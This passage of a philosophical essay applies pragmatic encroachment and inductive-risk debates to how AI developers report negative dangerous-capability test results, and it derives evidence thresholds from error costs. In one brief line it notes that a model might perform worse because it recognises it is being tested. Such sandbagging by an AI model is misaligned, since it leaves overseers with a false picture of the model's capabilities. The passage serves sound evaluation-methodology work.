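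Hawthorne has also tentatively suggested that knowledge depends on which possible errors are salient to a person, as well as on the stakes. This fits the bank case, where the wife's question brings an error to mind. Awkwardly, it also implies that an evaluation team that never thinks about weak elicitation could know something that a more careful team doesn't.

Stanley's view is the more radical because he thinks a person's evidence consists of everything the person knows. If high stakes take away some of that knowledge, they also take away evidence, and so change how probable the claim is for that person. Fantl and McGrath disagree, because they think stakes can change whether someone knows a claim without changing how probable it is.

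### Objections to the premises

One could resist the argument by saying that knowledge requires certainty. High stakes would then make no difference, because anyone who knows something has no chance of being wrong about it. But people would know very little. Nobody in the bank cases would know the opening hours, and neither evaluation team would know anything from 100 failed attempts. Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, say they would be glad to give up encroachment if someone could defend this view, but they know of no adequate defence.

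Other purists deny the link between knowledge and action. Baron Reed imagines a psychology experiment on Roman history in which each right answer earns a jellybean and each wrong one an extremely painful shock. The first question is whether Caesar was born in 100 BC. Reed thinks you might naturally say that you know the answer but that giving it isn't worth the risk. Roeber (2016) is a purist too, but in *The Pragmatic Encroachment Debate* he doesn't find this decisive, because you might just as naturally think about the shock and say that you don't know after all.

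Roeber uses an example with almost nothing at stake to challenge the principle that knowing something always makes it rational to act as if it were certain. A survey offers a keychain to anyone who picks the true statement in at least half of its questions. One question offers "Plato wrote the Republic" and "Either 1 = 1 or Plato wrote the Republic". You should choose the second, because it is true even if you are wrong about Plato. But if the principle were true and you knew that Plato wrote the Republic, choosing the first would be equally rational. So either the principle is false or you have suddenly stopped knowing who wrote the Republic, which is hard to believe.

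A developer faces a similar choice whenever a safeguard has no drawbacks. Adding the safeguard is better if the model is capable and no worse if it isn't, so a developer who knows that the model is incapable should still add it. Knowledge therefore does not always entitle people to ignore the chance of error. Fantl and McGrath treat the looser idea that people can rely on what they know as more basic than any technical version, and they could use it instead. Roeber replies that any link between knowledge and action loose enough to fit the survey example seems loose enough for purists to accept. This objection is the most serious problem for the argument for encroachment, although it doesn't show that encroachment is false.

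McGrath considers another reply, which accepts the first premise and rejects the second. On this reply, the traveller knows that the train is the local and has this as a reason to board, but the risk of error defeats that reason. McGrath looks for a familiar kind of defeat that would have this effect.

- A stronger reason can outweigh a weaker one. But people don't treat "the ice will hold me" and "the ice might not hold me" as two considerations to weigh against each other.
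- Some facts cancel a reason, as when a friend releases you from a promise to return a book. If weak warrant cancels the reason to board, however, the traveller didn't have enough warrant for it to be a reason, which contradicts the first premise.
- Other facts weaken a reason. You may have less reason to help a man in trouble if he brought it on himself. The fact that a train stops in Foxboro seems just as good a reason to board it when the trip is important.
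- An order can give a soldier a reason to set certain considerations aside. McGrath thinks such reasons affect which considerations people may act on, but not which actions are justified.

He concludes that nobody has yet given a plausible account of where the original argument goes wrong, but he doesn't claim to have proved it sound.

DeRose himself accepts both verdicts about the bank without accepting encroachment. He is a contextualist, meaning he thinks "know" sets a higher standard in some conversations than in others. Once the important cheque comes up, "know" requires more, so he truthfully says he doesn't know, even though he still meets the earlier, lower standard. Stanley objects that "know" would have to depend on context in a way quite unlike more familiar context-dependent words. Contextualism would also cause trouble for system cards, since a teacher and a biosecurity official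 may apply different standards to the same sentence.

*The pragmatics of pragmatic encroachment* (Lutz, 2014) defends a purist account based on how people communicate. Speakers often suggest more than their words literally mean. By saying "I know it will be open", DeRose would suggest that there is no need to check, so he might avoid saying it even if it is true. Fantl and McGrath doubt that this can explain why "I know this option is better, but I should take the other one" sounds absurd. The account explains more convincingly why a developer should be careful with the words "ruled out", since readers may conclude that the model doesn't need safeguards.

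Encroachers also have odd results to explain. If the traveller's interview in Foxboro is cancelled, the traveller may come to know where the train stops without learning anything about trains. Similarly, Team B might not know on Monday that the model lacks the ability, but know it on Tuesday because the developer has decided not to release the model. Fantl and McGrath reluctantly accept such results, but they point out that purists must also accept that people can regain knowledge quickly, for instance when incriminating emails about a politician turn out to be forgeries. The comparison helps them less than they suggest, because discovering a forgery changes the evidence about the politician, whereas Team B learns nothing about the model from a cancelled release.

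### What people say when researchers ask them

Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people share their reactions to the bank cases. Pinillos, in *Bank Cases, Stakes and Normative Facts*, describes a test of this assumption in which Rose and dozens of colleagues surveyed thousands of people around the world. In their story, either little or a great deal depends on a bank deposit by a man called Bob. In both versions, Bob says that he knows the bank will be open on Saturday, and it will be. Participants decided whether Bob knows this or only thinks he does. In general, the stakes made no difference to their answers.

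Pinillos suspected that philosophers, unlike other people, read into the story that Bob shouldn't rely on his evidence when so much depends on it. He therefore wrote in the high-stakes version that it was "not appropriate" for Bob and his wife to assume that the bank would be open, and in the low-stakes version that it was appropriate. He recruited 100 American adults online, gave each of them one version and excluded 11 who failed comprehension questions. Of the 49 remaining participants who read the low-stakes version, 35 (71 percent) said that Bob knew, compared with 5 of the 40 (12.5 percent) who read the high-stakes version. The effect remained when he included the participants he had excluded.

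This result is good evidence that people connect knowing something with being entitled to rely on it, which supports the first two premises. It is much weaker evidence that people respond to the stakes themselves. Participants read that an assumption was inappropriate "based on Bob's evidence", and some may have taken this to mean that the evidence was poor. The two studies don't contradict each other, since the stakes alone had no effect in one, and participants in the other were told explicitly what Bob could assume.

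In an earlier experiment, Pinillos asked how many times a student should proofread a paper before he knows that it has no typos. Participants said twice on average if a typo hardly mattered, and five times if a single typo would lose the student an important grade. Other researchers have replicated this kind of result. But participants may have answered how many times the student ought to check, which everyone agrees can depend on the stakes.

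This doesn't settle what knowledge is, because most people could be using the word wrongly, but it does matter for how developers should write. If people read system cards the way they read stories about Bob, a warning that a capability is dangerous won't make them more sceptical of the words "ruled out". Developers would also have to say that the evidence isn't strong enough to rely on.

### Stakes and probabilities

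Team B could avoid the word "know" and report a credence, such as 97 percent confidence that the model lacks the ability. Most accounts hold that the stakes alone give the team no reason to change this number. Fantl and McGrath illustrate this with a die. If someone offers you an enormous bet that it will land on six, the chance of a six doesn't change.

Stakes can still be evidence about whether a finding is true. A developer that stands to earn billions from a finding of "below threshold" may have tested less thoroughly, and readers who suspect this should be less confident in its result. Purists can agree, because less thorough testing makes the finding more likely to be false.

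A minority of philosophers think that practical considerations can affect credences more directly. The best case for this view concerns initial probabilities. Zoë Johnson King and Boris Babic argued in 2020 that when people have no specific information, practical factors can determine which initial probabilities they may rationally adopt. Evaluators of a new model can be in a similar position, and their choice can matter a lot. Suppose that a capable model would succeed once in every 200 attempts on average, and that an incapable one would never succeed. After 100 failures and no successes, a team that started out 10 percent confident that the model is capable should be about 6 percent confident, while a team that started at 50 percent should be at about 38 percent. When the evidence doesn't favour either starting point, it seems reasonable to choose the one that makes the worst mistake less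 likely.

Elizabeth Jackson and James Fritz defend a similar role for moral considerations. Gao adds that letting practical factors affect credences can be a sensible strategy for people with limited time and mental resources, even if an ideal reasoner wouldn't do it.

The main objection is that people whose confidence changes with the stakes can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars if the model has the ability. When the stakes are high, an evaluator is 20 percent confident that it does and buys the ticket for 20 dollars, which seems a fair price. If the stakes then fall and the evaluator's confidence drops to 5 percent without new evidence, 5 dollars seems a fair price at which to sell it. After selling, the evaluator has lost 15 dollars whether or not the model has the ability.

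Raising the estimated probability of a mistake because the stakes are high also risks counting the stakes twice. Anyone deciding whether to release a model should already consider how bad a mistake would be, so the higher estimate would make them more cautious than they meant to be. Readers who face different decisions also couldn't tell how much of a published probability came from the tests and how much from the developer's caution. It would be better to publish results for several starting probabilities. The minority view also gives no reason to treat Team A and Team B differently, because both teams began with the same probability.

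Sarah Moss gives moral considerations a role that doesn't require changing credences. She thinks that probabilistic beliefs can be knowledge, and that moral considerations may affect whether they are, even if they don't affect whether the beliefs are justified. Her examples are beliefs about individuals that rest on statistics about their racial group. Someone who relies only on the statistics hasn't ruled out that the individual is an exception. By analogy, Team B might be justified by earlier models' performance in being 97 percent confident, without knowing that this is the right level of confidence for the new model.

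### When other people bear the harm

In the bank cases, the person who claims to know also suffers if the claim is false. A developer's claim about biological weapons is different, because if it is false, most of the victims would be people who had no part in making the claim.

In *What's a(t) stake?*, Baumann proposes measuring the stakes relevant to knowledge by taking the difference between how good it is to act on a claim when it is true and when it is false, then multiplying this by the probability that the claim is false. The result depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Suppose an error would cause $10 trillion of damage, but the company that made it is worth $100 billion and its owners can lose no more than that, which is 1 percent of the damage. If only the owners' losses counted, making the disaster ten times worse wouldn't raise the stakes, and the company could know that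 its model is safe more easily than a public body that cared about everyone affected.

Baumann's example makes this look even stranger. You are beside a frozen lake with your worst enemy, who weighs exactly as much as you do. Since you don't mind if he falls in, you might know that the ice will hold him but not that it will hold you, even though you could infer one from the other.

Encroachers can avoid the worst of this by returning to the third premise of their own argument, which is about whether someone is justified in acting. Harm to strangers clearly affects that. A company isn't justified in releasing a dangerous model just because its shareholders are safe. The stakes should therefore include the harm to everyone the decision affects. This answers the question about developers, but the oddity about the ice partly remains, since people can still face different decisions about the same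 facts.

Contextualists would look instead at who is talking about knowledge. A member of the public who asks whether the developer really knows may be using a demanding standard, and could truthfully say that the developer doesn't know. Fantl and McGrath concede that such cases are difficult for encroachers who consider only the stakes of the person said to know.

Some people also don't realise how high the stakes are. A contractor might score answers about laboratory methods without being told which pathogen they concern. Stanley thinks high stakes can undermine a person's knowledge even when the person is unaware of them, but Fantl and McGrath disagree. This dispute doesn't help the developer, because whoever approves the system card knows what the test was for.

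### One null result, two decisions

A developer may also use the same result for decisions of very different importance. Suppose it uses Team B's 100 failures to decide whether to show a safety notice to students who will use the model in a small, supervised course. It also uses them to decide whether to publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which would let anyone run the model without supervision. The evidence might be enough to leave out the notice but not nearly enough to publish the weights.

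Reed gives an everyday version of the problem. Several forecasts say that it will probably rain, so you take an umbrella to work. You have also promised to water your grandmother's roses, and it is very important that they get water every day, so you stop to water them despite the forecasts. You act as if it will rain when you take the umbrella, but not when you water the roses. If knowledge depends on what you can act on, you seem both to know and not to know that it will rain.

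Roeber suggests that encroachers could avoid the contradiction by saying that you know a claim only if you could rationally act as if it were true in every choice you face whose best option depends on it. On this view, the most serious decision sets the standard for all of them. You therefore don't know that it will rain, and Team B's developer doesn't know that the model lacks the ability while it is considering publishing the weights, even when it is only deciding about the notice.

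The developer could still leave out the notice, since acting on a high probability doesn't require knowledge. The harder problem is that, after publication, a hospital or government may use the statement for a decision the developer never considered, and the developer cannot adjust the statement for each reader. It can give readers the results, the test conditions and its remaining doubts, which they can weigh against their own stakes.

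### What Team B could write

The table shows the case in which the model lacks both abilities and 100 failures are enough for Team A to act on but not for Team B.

| View | Does Team A know? | Does Team B know? | What the stakes change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purism, without requiring certainty | Yes, if the evidence meets the general standard | The same answer as for Team A | What the team should do |
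| Knowledge requires certainty | No | No | What the team should do |
| Contextualism | Yes, by an everyday standard | No, by the standard of a high-stakes conversation | What "know" means |
| Encroachment, as Fantl and McGrath defend it | It can | No | What the team should do and whether it knows |
| Encroachment, as Stanley defends it | It can | No | What the team should do, whether it knows, and its evidence and probabilities |

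A purist who thinks the evidence is strong enough for knowledge could let Team B write, "We know that the model lacks this ability, but our evidence does not justify releasing it without safeguards." This sounds strange, but it is not contradictory if purists are right that knowing something does not always justify acting on it. An encroacher would have Team B write, "The model failed all 100 attempts and we think it probably lacks this ability, but we do not know this well enough to release it without safeguards."

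The two drafts recommend the same decision. A purist also has good reason to prefer the second, because readers who see only the first half of the first draft may assume they can rely on it. Both sides would have Team B test further or keep the safeguards rather than publish "We have ruled out this capability" on its own as grounds for release. Richard Rudner's older argument, that scientists should consider how serious a mistake would be when deciding whether to accept a hypothesis, leads to similar advice.

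Encroachers and purists still disagree about Team A. An encroacher can let it publish the short sentence on evidence that isn't enough for Team B, while a purist has to apply one standard of knowledge to both. If the developer cancels the release, an encroacher may have to let Team B say that it knows, but a purist would ask for new evidence first. The purist's rule is better for system cards, because readers expect a finding about a model to change only when someone learns something about the model.

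Encroachment may be more useful in deciding which tests to run next. Some philosophers think that knowing a claim means ruling out the relevant ways it could be false. Gao describes a version of this view in which higher stakes make more remote possibilities relevant. Team A might need to rule out only a badly worded prompt. Team B might also have to consider a patient user with better tools, a retrained copy of the model, or a model that performs worse because it recognises the test. Another 100 attempts with the same prompts would not rule out any of these.

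## Error costs in accepting and reporting a negative finding

Whatever Team B knows, it still has to decide what to report. A developer that writes "ruled out" in a system card treats the matter as settled, and other people then make plans on that basis. Philosophers of science call this accepting a hypothesis, and since the 1950s they have argued about whether scientists can do it without considering how bad a mistake would be. They use Carl Hempel's phrase "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

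### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot. Step by step, his argument is:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
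5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner's examples were a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We should demand much more confidence before accepting that the drug is safe than before accepting that the buckles are sound. Rudner relied on the judgment in step 4 rather than on scientists' choice of topics or their personal biases. His opponents could reply that topic choice and bias lie outside scientific method, but the judgment is harder to set aside because scientists make it when they draw a conclusion.

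In some later versions of the argument, such as the one Henschen sets out in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, the scientist assigns a probability to the hypothesis and then decides whether it is high enough. Rudner thought that even someone who judges only how strong the evidence is, without assigning a probability, has to decide whether it is strong enough. That would include the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case, who rated the support for each claim in words.

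清水 (2021) works through the buckle example with numbers in *認識論と倫理学の交差点としての「帰納のリスク」*, a Japanese survey of the debate. Normally 1 percent of the buckles are faulty. An inspector checks 20 from a lot of 1,000 and passes the lot if no more than two are faulty. A lot in which 10 percent are faulty will pass about 68 percent of the time. If the inspector passes a lot only when none of the 20 are faulty, that falls to about 12 percent, but the share of normal lots rejected rises from 0.1 percent to 18 percent. Checking more buckles would reduce both kinds of error but would take more work. With a fixed sample size, the inspector has to decide how much worse it is to sell a bad lot than to scrap a good one.

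Caution can also require a less strict test. In a drug trial that starts by assuming no harm, the worse mistake is to keep that assumption when it is false. 清水 points out that researchers should then allow more false alarms than usual. The same issue arises in trials of whether models give people help with biological weapons.

Acceptance is different from both knowledge and credence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which people cannot choose to have. Accepting a claim, in his account, means adopting it as a premise in reasoning, which people can choose to do for many reasons. A safety team could be 94 percent confident that a model lacks an ability and still accept, for planning purposes, that the model has it. OpenAI did something similar when it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. Rudner's claim is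 more modest than pragmatic encroachment because, as Fantl and McGrath note, it concerns a decision that is at least sometimes voluntary. Someone who thinks stakes never affect knowledge can still agree with all five steps.

### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example is the claim that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and the claim doesn't specify who will get the vaccine. A scientist who accepts or rejects it once for everyone will therefore use the wrong standard for either the physician or the vet. Even the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey would have the scientist give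 both of them the same probability that the claim is true and let each decide whether to use the vaccine.

This point applies well to system cards, whose readers range from schools to governments. C. West Churchman, who had made an argument like Rudner's, replied that manufacturers don't know exactly how people will use their products either, but they can still do market research and educate their customers. An AI developer knows more than those manufacturers about one use of its finding, because it will rely on the finding when deciding whether to release the model.

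Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who says the probability of a hypothesis is *p* has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view. Another difficulty is that physics books state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability. Jeffrey conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to his view.

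Team B's case shows why the objection matters. To turn 100 failures into a probability, the team has to assume how often a capable model would succeed. If the team starts out 10 percent confident that the model is capable and assumes a success rate of once in 200 attempts, it ends up, as before, at about 6 percent. If it assumes once in 50, it ends up at about 1.5 percent, and if it assumes once in 1,000, at about 9 percent. The team cannot determine from the attempts which rate to use. If it publishes "6 percent" and stands behind the figure, it has accepted an assumption that could be wrong, and that error could harm a reader who relies on the figure.

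The team could report how confident it feels without vouching for the number. That avoids acceptance, but according to 清水, Cohen and others object that it passes the scientists' biases on to the reader uncorrected.

Rudner is right that reporting a probability still requires a judgment, but that judgment may matter much less than a verdict would. A reader who would withhold the model at any probability above 1 percent will do so whether the team reports 1.5 percent or 9 percent. Jeffrey's proposal is therefore better than Rudner's rejoinder suggests, at least when the team also publishes the results for the other assumptions.

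### Levi's purely epistemic standards

In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984, reprinted from 1960), Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses but denied that practical consequences should affect when they do so. Franco (2024), in *A Historical Perspective on Value Judgments, Value-Neutrality, and Values in Science*, quotes him as holding that a person can accept a hypothesis as true "without having a practical objective". In Levi's view, rules of inference that all scientists share determine how probable a hypothesis must be before they accept it.

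In a simple version of such rules, every right answer is equally good and every wrong answer is equally bad. A scientist who must choose between two hypotheses should then accept the more probable one. Levi refined this in several ways, such as letting scientists suspend judgment. But the number of people who might die would be irrelevant in every version, so Team A and Team B would need equally strong evidence.

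The statistician Jerzy Neyman held that to accept a hypothesis is only to decide on one action rather than another, without necessarily believing anything. Levi argued against this view, which some people drew from statistics, and in *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* he examined whether statistical methods support it. He was right to separate believing a hypothesis from deciding how to act, because an astronomer can conclude that a distant star has a planet without planning to do anything about it.

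Franco also describes James Leach's reply that no hypothesis is entirely free of practical considerations. Rudner's defenders don't need such a broad claim, because a capability threshold exists to trigger safeguards. A developer that declares a model "below threshold" is therefore accepting a claim for a practical purpose. Levi's standards could suit a research paper about what the model can do, but they are not enough to settle whether the developer may leave out the safeguards.

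### Douglas and the choices made during research

Rudner located the value judgment at the end of an investigation, when the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that scientists face the same risk of error earlier, when they choose methods, record data and interpret results. Her main example is a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours, and three other groups re-examined the same slides over the next 14 years.

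According to 清水, the original researchers found tumours in 34 of one set of 50 rats, of which 11 were malignant, while a re-examination of the set in 1990 found tumours in 18, of which 4 were malignant. Experts who call doubtful slides healthy will tend to underestimate the danger, and those who call them cancerous will tend to exaggerate it. Douglas reports that an industry-sponsored re-examination helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. She concludes that even people who report only "raw" data have made choices with foreseeable harmful consequences.

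Evaluators of a frontier model face at least five such choices.

Suppose four of Team B's 100 answers each contain one error that a careful novice might notice but are otherwise correct. A strict grader would record no successes, and a lenient one would record four. Strict grading makes a false negative more likely if novices can repair such answers, and lenient grading makes a false positive more likely if they cannot. The team could study whether novices notice the errors, but some cases will probably remain doubtful.

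Whether a test result counts as negative depends partly on which humans the developer compares the model with. If experts score between 40 and 70 percent on a test and average 55, a model that scores 50 beats the weakest expert but not the average one. A developer that treats a model as dangerous only if it beats the average expert will miss more dangerous models than one that uses the weakest expert as the threshold. In a study of novices, the group working without the model might have an afternoon and a search engine, or two weeks and a university library. The better equipped this group is, the smaller the model's uplift will look. The right choice depends on what real attackers would have, but developers rarely know that precisely.

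Eliciting a model's capabilities with more prompting and training generally makes false negatives less likely. But testers go too far if they give hints that no realistic attacker could provide, because they then credit the model with their own expertise. OpenAI asked its two pandemic experts to use minimal prompts, which suits a study of inexperienced adversaries but would be a poor choice if skilled attackers were the main concern.

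If a capable model would succeed once in 200 attempts, extending the test from 100 attempts to 500 cuts the chance of seeing no success from 61 percent to about 8 percent. But longer testing makes honest users wait, and if staff use the model in the meantime without special safeguards, any danger persists while the tests go on.

Research on chemicals shows that waiting can do more harm than acting on a rough answer. 清水 describes a scenario by Carl Cranor with 400 carcinogens. With a slow, careful method, 326 go unassessed and regulators restrict about 7 too strictly. With a quick method, all 400 are assessed but regulators restrict about 51 too strictly. The quick method is better if an unassessed carcinogen does more than about 13.5 percent as much harm as an excessive restriction. But 清水 points out that the quick method's two largest errors in the underlying data were underestimates, although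 the scenario treats them as overestimates. A faster method could therefore let some dangerous chemicals through, just as a hurried evaluation could miss a dangerous model.

One success in 100 might be luck or a grading mistake. A developer that treats a model as capable after one success will restrict some harmless models, but waiting for 20 successes could mean releasing a dangerous one. For some tests, such as Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory workflow, nobody has set the score at which a model counts as capable.

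Someone who reads only "0 out of 100" cannot see any of these choices or tell how cautious the finding is overall, since cautious choices at several stages add up and a lenient choice at one stage can cancel out a cautious one at another. Douglas observes that scientific papers usually describe what the scientists did without mentioning the alternatives. An evaluator can do better with little extra work by publishing the count under both grading rules and saying which alternative choices would have changed the conclusion.

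### A verdict or a probability report

Replying to arguments like these in 2013, the philosopher Gregor Betz argued that scientists can avoid such value judgments by stating their uncertainty and hedging their findings until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. Team B could write that a strict grader found no successes in 100 attempts with certain prompts, and give the probability that follows from each of several assumptions, rather than claim that the model lacks the ability. Each statement would then be a record of what happened or a piece of arithmetic, and it is hard to see why it would need much more evidence.

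This works well for uncertainty that the team can describe. Douglas points out that scientists often cannot estimate how an early choice affects the result. For example, epidemiologists use death certificates, which are sometimes wrong, without knowing the error rate for rare diseases. Team B may have no good estimate of the chance that a better prompt would have worked. The team can report this, but readers must then decide how to use a probability that leaves out an important source of error.

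Past priorities also affect which uncertainties people can measure. 清水 gives the example of climate models, which scientists may have developed to predict surface temperature well at the expense of other variables. Uncertainty estimates made with those models reflect the same priorities. Similarly, a developer that has spent years writing virology tests may be able to give a careful probability for virology but only a guess for a threat it has neglected.

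Hedging can also lead to harmful errors. A report with 12 assumptions and a range from 1 to 40 percent might be accurate, but a busy official could read it as "probably fine". Douglas argues that policymakers usually lack the expertise to interpret such data and need scientists to do it for them. She mentions the physicist Hans Bethe, who worked out before the first atomic test in 1945 that the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Few people outside the project could have thought of that danger, let alone checked it. Similarly, the person who graded Team B's answers may be the only one who knows how close the four failures came to succeeding.

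If the evaluator issues a verdict, an expert has interpreted the test results and everyone knows whether the safeguards apply, but the verdict depends on the evaluator's own view of acceptable risk. If the evaluator reports a probability and its assumptions instead, others can check them and decide for themselves how bad each kind of error would be. The final judgment then falls to someone who knows less about the tests.

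Safety frameworks require a developer to say whether a model has reached a level such as High, which limits how far the developer can avoid giving a verdict. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers must make value judgments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate. Experts who must express their confidence in a word such as "likely" can choose the wrong word, so they have to decide which mistake would be worse.

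It therefore seems best for evaluators to report probabilities and assumptions, and for a separate person or board to give the verdict. The evaluators should also say which assumption they trust least and how the result would change without it. Whoever gives the verdict should state how much remaining risk they were prepared to accept. Evaluators would still make some value judgments, but the largest one would not fall to people whose main expertise is in testing models, and outsiders could dispute it without disputing the data.

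### Is "we cannot rule it out" neutral?

When developers write "We cannot rule it out" about biological weapons in a system card, they suggest that the remaining chance is large enough to matter, even though the phrase sounds like a way of withholding judgment. The phrase is literally true of almost any ability, because no number of failed attempts gives certainty, but developers don't use their system cards to list every harmless thing that a model might be able to do.

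Suppose Team A and Team B each put the chance that their model has the capability they tested for at 6 percent. Team A might write that its model cannot solve the ticket seller's puzzles, while Team B writes that it cannot rule out that its model could help with pathogens. The teams are equally confident, so the difference in wording must come from the stakes. A reader who sees only the two sentences could easily conclude that Team B found more evidence of danger.

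A developer could also describe Team B's results by writing "we have no definitive evidence that the model can do this". That is as true as the earlier sentence, but it makes safeguards sound optional rather than necessary. Choosing between the two sentences is a judgment about which error to avoid. Team B could make that judgment explicit by reporting both its estimate from the evidence and the threshold it set based on the stakes, as in "We put the chance at 6 percent, and would have needed it to be below 1 percent to rule the capability out."

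### Wishful and fearful thinking

If the stakes can affect what evaluators accept, a developer that wants to release a model might persuade itself that the model is harmless. *Inductive Risk* criticizes the use of social values to manage the risk of error and warns that it leads to wishful thinking. Evaluators who fear a pandemic could make the opposite error and mistake a vague answer for evidence of a dangerous capability.

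The main answer to this worry comes from Hempel, who separated rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis from rules for how much support is enough to accept it, and allowed values to affect only the second. Douglas similarly writes that values "cannot act in place of evidence" and can only help determine how much of it we require. Team A might accept that its model is incapable once the chance of capability is below 10 percent, while Team B requires less than 1 percent. Both can agree that the chance is 6 percent after 100 failures. If Team B raised its estimate to 30 percent because pandemics are terrible, it would be misreading its data.

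The line is less clear for doubtful answers, since Douglas herself lets the costs of error influence how scientists classify them. A team may have good reason to count repairable answers as successes when a false negative would be catastrophic. To guard against fearful thinking, it should write this rule before seeing the results, so that graders don't invent it in response to an alarming answer. It should also apply the rule to every answer and publish the strict count as well.

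Even a rule that looks acceptable can serve wishful thinking. 清水 imagines researchers who design a drug trial to make a false finding of effectiveness more likely, because that finding would suit them. They might say that they had only decided how much evidence was enough. A developer could do the same by comparing its model with the world's best virologists, so that almost any score falls below the threshold. Hempel's distinction doesn't prevent this, because the developer can report the score honestly. The developer is at fault for giving its own convenience more weight than other people's safety, which is a good reason to let someone else set the comparison and the threshold.

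Jeffrey criticises a form of extreme caution in which people choose as if nature were trying to make things as bad as possible for them. He points out that nature is indifferent to what people want. Malicious users, however, will look for the prompts that testers missed. This gives Team B a good reason to test more aggressively, but it doesn't change the result of any of its 100 failed attempts.

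## How stakes set the amount of evidence required

In the earlier example, Team A would accept a 10 percent chance that its model has the ability, while Team B would accept only 1 percent. Decision theory can be used to derive such thresholds from the losses that the two possible errors would cause. An option's expected loss is the probability that choosing it is a mistake multiplied by the loss from that mistake, and the basic rule is to choose the option with the smaller expected loss.

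### From the costs of error to a limit on the odds

Suppose a developer has two options. It can treat the model as incapable and release it without special safeguards, or treat it as capable and add them. The first option is a mistake only if the model is capable, so its expected loss is the probability of capability times the cost of a false negative. The second is a mistake only if the model is incapable, so its expected loss is the probability of incapability times the cost of a false positive. The developer should treat the model as incapable only if the first figure is no larger than the second, which means:

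probability of capability ÷ probability of incapability ≤ cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a false negative

The left side is the odds that the model is capable. The right side is 1/L, where L is the loss ratio, the loss from a false negative divided by the loss from a false positive. If a false negative would be 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the odds that the model is capable must be no higher than 1 to 1,000.

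The odds after testing, called the posterior odds, depend on two things. The prior odds, O, are the odds of capability before the test. The likelihood ratio, R, is how probable the result is if the model is capable, divided by how probable it is if the model is not. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds are O × R, so the rule becomes:

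O × R ≤ 1/L, or equivalently R ≤ 1/(L × O)

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same limit. The paper is a preprint from the research group of a company, APIsec, and has not been peer reviewed, but this part of its algebra is correct.

Stakes affect only L. They don't change the prior odds or the likelihood ratio, which describe the evidence, so the rule respects Hempel's distinction.

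### The two teams with numbers

Suppose both teams start out 20 percent confident that the model has the ability they are testing for, so O is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that a capable model would succeed in 5 percent of attempts and an incapable one in none. A capable model would then fail 100 times in a row with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.0059, while an incapable model would be certain to fail all 100. R is therefore about 0.0059 for both teams, and their posterior odds are about 0.0015, or roughly 1 to 680.

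If L is 10 for Team A's ticket puzzles, R can be as high as 0.4, so only 18 failures were needed and 100 are more than enough. If L is 1,000 for Team B's pathogen test, R can be at most 0.004. Team B's R of 0.0059 is too high, and the team needs 108 failures to meet the limit. If L were 10,000, it would need 153.

This supports the view that the same evidence can be enough for one team and not for the other. But Team B is only eight attempts short, although a mistake would be 100 times as costly for it, relative to a false alarm, as for Team A. Each failure multiplies R by 0.95, so about 45 more failures divide it by ten. If s is the success rate of a capable model and ln is the natural logarithm, the number of attempts has to be at least:

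ln(L × O) ÷ −ln(1 − s), which is roughly ln(L × O) ÷ s when s is small

The required number of consecutive failures grows only with the logarithm of the stakes, but it is inversely proportional to the success rate. The table gives this number for prior odds of 0.25.

| Loss ratio | Highest R allowed | Capable model succeeds 1 time in 20 | 1 time in 200 | 1 time in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 18 | 183 | 1,833 |
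| 1,000 | 0.004 | 108 | 1,102 | 11,041 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 153 | 1,561 | 15,645 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000004 | 243 | 2,480 | 24,853 |

Raising the loss ratio from 1,000 to a million requires 135 more attempts in the first success-rate column. Lowering the success rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200 requires almost 1,000 more at the same stakes. At 1 in 200, 100 failures wouldn't be enough even for Team A, because R would be about 0.61. A developer and its critics may therefore gain more from arguing about how often a capable model would succeed than about how bad a pandemic would be.

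Falling slightly short of the threshold of 108 failures is also only a small mistake. If Team B releases the model without safeguards after 100 failures, which is the wrong choice under the rule, its expected loss is about 1.5 times what it would be with safeguards.

### The rule of three

Even if Team B doesn't know how often a capable model would succeed, it can work out which success rates its failures make implausible. If the success rate were above 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95 percent, 100 failures in a row would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the general formula for this bound as 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of attempts and α is the chance of error the tester will tolerate. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound at 5 percent is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur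 credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

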